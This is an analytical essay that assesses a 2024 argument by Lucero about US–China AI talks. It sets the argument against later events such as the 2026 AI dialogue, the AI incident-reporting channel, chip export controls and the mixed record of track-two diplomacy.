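The United States mostly regulates AI sector by sector. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, has rules for medical products that use AI. Lucero saw legal as well as political reasons for this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told federal agencies to use AI more and to update their own rules. Lucero thought the administration had probably concluded that it lacked authority to regulate private use. He overlooked one part of the order, which used a defence production law to make companies training the most powerful models report their safety tests.

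Lucero also doubted that Congress could pass a general AI law like the European Union's, and expected legal challenges if it did. He cited two 2024 Supreme Court decisions, which he read as supporting the idea that code, including the algorithms that moderate online content, is constitutionally protected speech.

Of the two cases, only Moody v. NetChoice gives his argument much support. It concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts. A majority of the justices said that choosing and arranging posts for a feed can be protected expression. But they sent both states' cases back to the lower courts, and they left open whether the same applies to an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. In Murthy v. Missouri, two states and several individuals had sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts. The Court ruled that they had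 no standing to sue, so it did not decide the free speech question. Neither decision has much bearing on a law that would, for instance, require safety tests for AI models.

National security is the exception, because the government has broad powers over military AI and, Lucero wrote, "arguably" over exports of advanced chips. He thought this explained Washington's choice of representatives in Geneva: Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's envoy for emerging technology. They wanted to discuss specific dangers that their government could act on, such as autonomous weapons or powerful AI tools reaching non-state actors.

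### The Chinese side

The foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese delegation. Lucero took this to mean that Beijing saw the talks as about US–China relations first and AI second. The Party's leaders claim "discourse power" over AI, the right to lead discussion of it and set its terms, and he thought they would not hand that power to technical experts or company bosses. Few people in the industry had dared to contradict national policy since the crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022, and Jack Ma of Alibaba could not travel the world proposing ways to govern AI the way Sam Altman of OpenAI could.

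Chinese officials also refused to discuss AI's risks separately from American export controls. Lucero explained that many Chinese experts considered the risks distant, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Some suspected that Washington was using the talks to keep China in second place.

Others describe the Geneva talks in much the same way. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also blames mismatched delegations.

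In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former US official, blamed poor preparation for the "shambolic" 2024 talks, saying the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Diplomats can correct that before the next meeting. If Hass is right, official talks could achieve more than Lucero expected, even if neither country changes its institutions.

### What he wants from unofficial talks

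Lucero thinks unofficial, or track-two, dialogue is most useful for working out how an agreement would operate. Far more people and agencies use AI than nuclear weapons, to which it is often compared, and no president is going to approve every use of a drone. So besides agreeing on a principle for lethal autonomous weapons, each side would need to know how the other's armed forces would apply it. Track-two participants can examine that in detail.

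He also had two simpler goals. The first was to ensure that humans decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He thought the countries could cooperate on this even though they would never agree about, say, online misinformation. The second was a crisis hotline like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Armed forces were already using AI in war, and tensions were rising around Taiwan and in the South China Sea.

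His example of successful talks concerns fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that traffickers make with chemicals from China. Biden raised the problem with Xi in 2023. Lucero wrote that track-two dialogues and cooperation between law enforcement agencies began to produce results after the two leaders reached an agreement.

This example is weaker than he suggests. The leaders agreed first, so it isn't evidence that unofficial talks prepare the ground for official agreements. He also doesn't separate what the experts contributed from what the police did. Fentanyl didn't remain a narrow, technical problem either. In May 2025 it became part of a tariff deal in which both countries promised "aggressive actions" against the trade, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win*.

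Lucero wanted regulators, not only outsiders, to have more chances to meet their counterparts. The talks in Geneva had included some of the agencies that govern AI. He also saw some benefit in competition, because both countries were giving AI tools away. Shanghai AI Lab had released a video model that could help developers train self-driving cars, and American companies had released open models that anyone could use, including people in China.

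### What the governments have agreed since

One of Lucero's goals became a joint position within months, when Biden and Xi each said in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither leader made his position depend on the other's. The two leaders negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

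Official talks on AI risk then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to open a dialogue between their governments. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

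Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later said the first AI dialogue had taken place as part of that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

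Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

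The incident channel is the closest match to Lucero's hotline, but much of it is still undecided. Two months after the announcement, the governments had not said who would staff it, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that a verbal promise was not enough. It wanted rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if a country failed to report one.

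Bessent has been the main American spokesman for the dialogue, and He Lifeng was his counterpart in September. Neither comes from the offices that led the Geneva talks. Wallstreetcn reported that a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and that the ministry's spokesperson referred the question to the responsible Chinese department. This suggests that the foreign ministry is no longer in charge, so Lucero's account is probably out of date on this point.

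Lucero had written that China's view of the whole relationship would determine which specific agreements were possible, and this broader point about politics has held up better. In 2024 American officials tried to keep AI separate from the rest of the relationship. In 2026 they held the first exchange inside a trade negotiation, with the Treasury Secretary as their lead, which is closer to how Beijing had wanted to proceed. The talks also resumed when the two leaders were getting on unusually well.

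The American agenda is still fairly technical, though. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent then announced that they had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, gives only the American account.

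Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not. He did not explain what a human would have to do to count as involved, which is the sort of question Lucero wanted track-two specialists to work through.

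It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date separate from the Shenzhen summit, and AsiaOne's story on the results does not mention a session.

### American policy since the essay

Some of the American policies Lucero described are no longer in place. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July, his administration published an AI Action Plan that promoted open models for their "geostrategic value". According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he has since signed an order setting up a framework for AI companies to work with the government on their models' risks.

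Washington has also gone further in controlling a private company's AI than Lucero's account might suggest. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to restrict foreign access to two new models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from public use. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable, but in July it still limited Mythos to approved American users. Because the government used export controls, the case fits the national security exception that Lucero identified.

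He was right that export controls on chips would last, though their terms have changed. By November 2026, Chinese buyers could get Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules on more advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the summit left unresolved.

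### The case against talking

Some American critics think China has little reason to give anything up in talks. As Kimmel, a former US diplomat who supports dialogue, explains their argument, long negotiations preserve the status quo, which often suits Beijing, and let China look like a "responsible power" while it delays binding rules. Kimmel adds that Washington may also want to talk and do nothing. Lucero had made a similar point in 2024, writing that both governments would keep giving "lip service" to dialogue.

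Critics also fear that China will use safety talks to attack export controls, as it did in Geneva. Singer supports dialogue but rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the talks. That may be hard while AI and trade are discussed in the same forum, although the September announcements did not include a chips-for-safety deal.

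Agreements on AI are also hard to verify. Kimmel cites as a warning the 2015 promise by Xi and President Obama that neither government would knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge, and it did not last. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that AI talks would probably lead to more theft of intellectual property.

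A hotline can also fail when someone needs it. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

People who run track-two dialogues reply that talks do not require trust. Hass and David Edelman, also a former US official, have taken part for seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Edelman told Brookings that the dialogue rests on mutual interest because both countries fear an accidental conflict and the misuse of AI by non-state actors. He said that officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, and that track two lets experts test ideas that governments can later deny or ignore. Hass added that progress is "very jagged" and that some meetings seem to achieve nothing.

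This is a good reply to the charge that talking to a rival is naive, but it doesn't solve the problem of verification. MacCarthy and Schonander come closer to solving it with an idea from Matt Sheehan, who suggests that the two countries act in "parallel". Each would share its methods for testing and controlling AI, then adopt whatever it found useful, without waiting for a concession. They wouldn't need to check on each other because they wouldn't be relying on promises.

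This approach cannot restrain a government that wants to take a risk. It would work for sharing ways to stop terrorists from misusing a model, because both governments already want that. It would do much less for autonomous weapons, where each side might fear losing a military advantage by holding back. Lucero's "targeted bargains" would presumably require each side to give something up, but his essay does not explain how either could check that the other had done so.

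Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept a place in risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US". But Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who works with Edelman on the Brookings dialogue, agrees with much of Lucero's case. She called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow topics where both countries clearly face the same risk.

To test how widely such optimism is shared, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on track-two dialogue or AI safety. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about almost every topic. Kimmel found the participants through personal contacts and referrals,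 so the poll is only suggestive. Still, Lucero organises track-two dialogues himself, so the poll gives some reason for caution about his confidence in them.

### Did unofficial talks produce the official results?

Many unofficial talks took place before the 2026 agreements. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts 12 track-two dialogues between China and the West. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of such talks at universities and think tanks.

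Some of their ideas also appeared before the official versions. In May 2026 Xiao Qian proposed a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, four months before the governments agreed to create one. But others, including Lucero in 2024, had proposed something similar, and the Cold War hotline was a well-known precedent, so officials could easily have thought of it themselves.

Other causes are at least as plausible. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the return of official talks to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. That would support Lucero's prediction that dialogue might increase once the risks of AI became real. The newsletter on the May 2026 agreement attributes the 2024 nuclear statement to the official Geneva talks, which Lucero and Singer considered disappointing.

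Hass and Edelman do not name any official agreement that came from their dialogue. Track two talks appeal to governments because they are deniable, but this also makes their influence hard to trace, since an official who borrows an idea need not say where it came from. The public evidence shows that unofficial talks preceded the official results, but not that they caused them. Lucero's claim that track two could achieve "much more" than official dialogue is unproven, and the main agreements on record since 2024 all came from meetings between leaders or senior officials.
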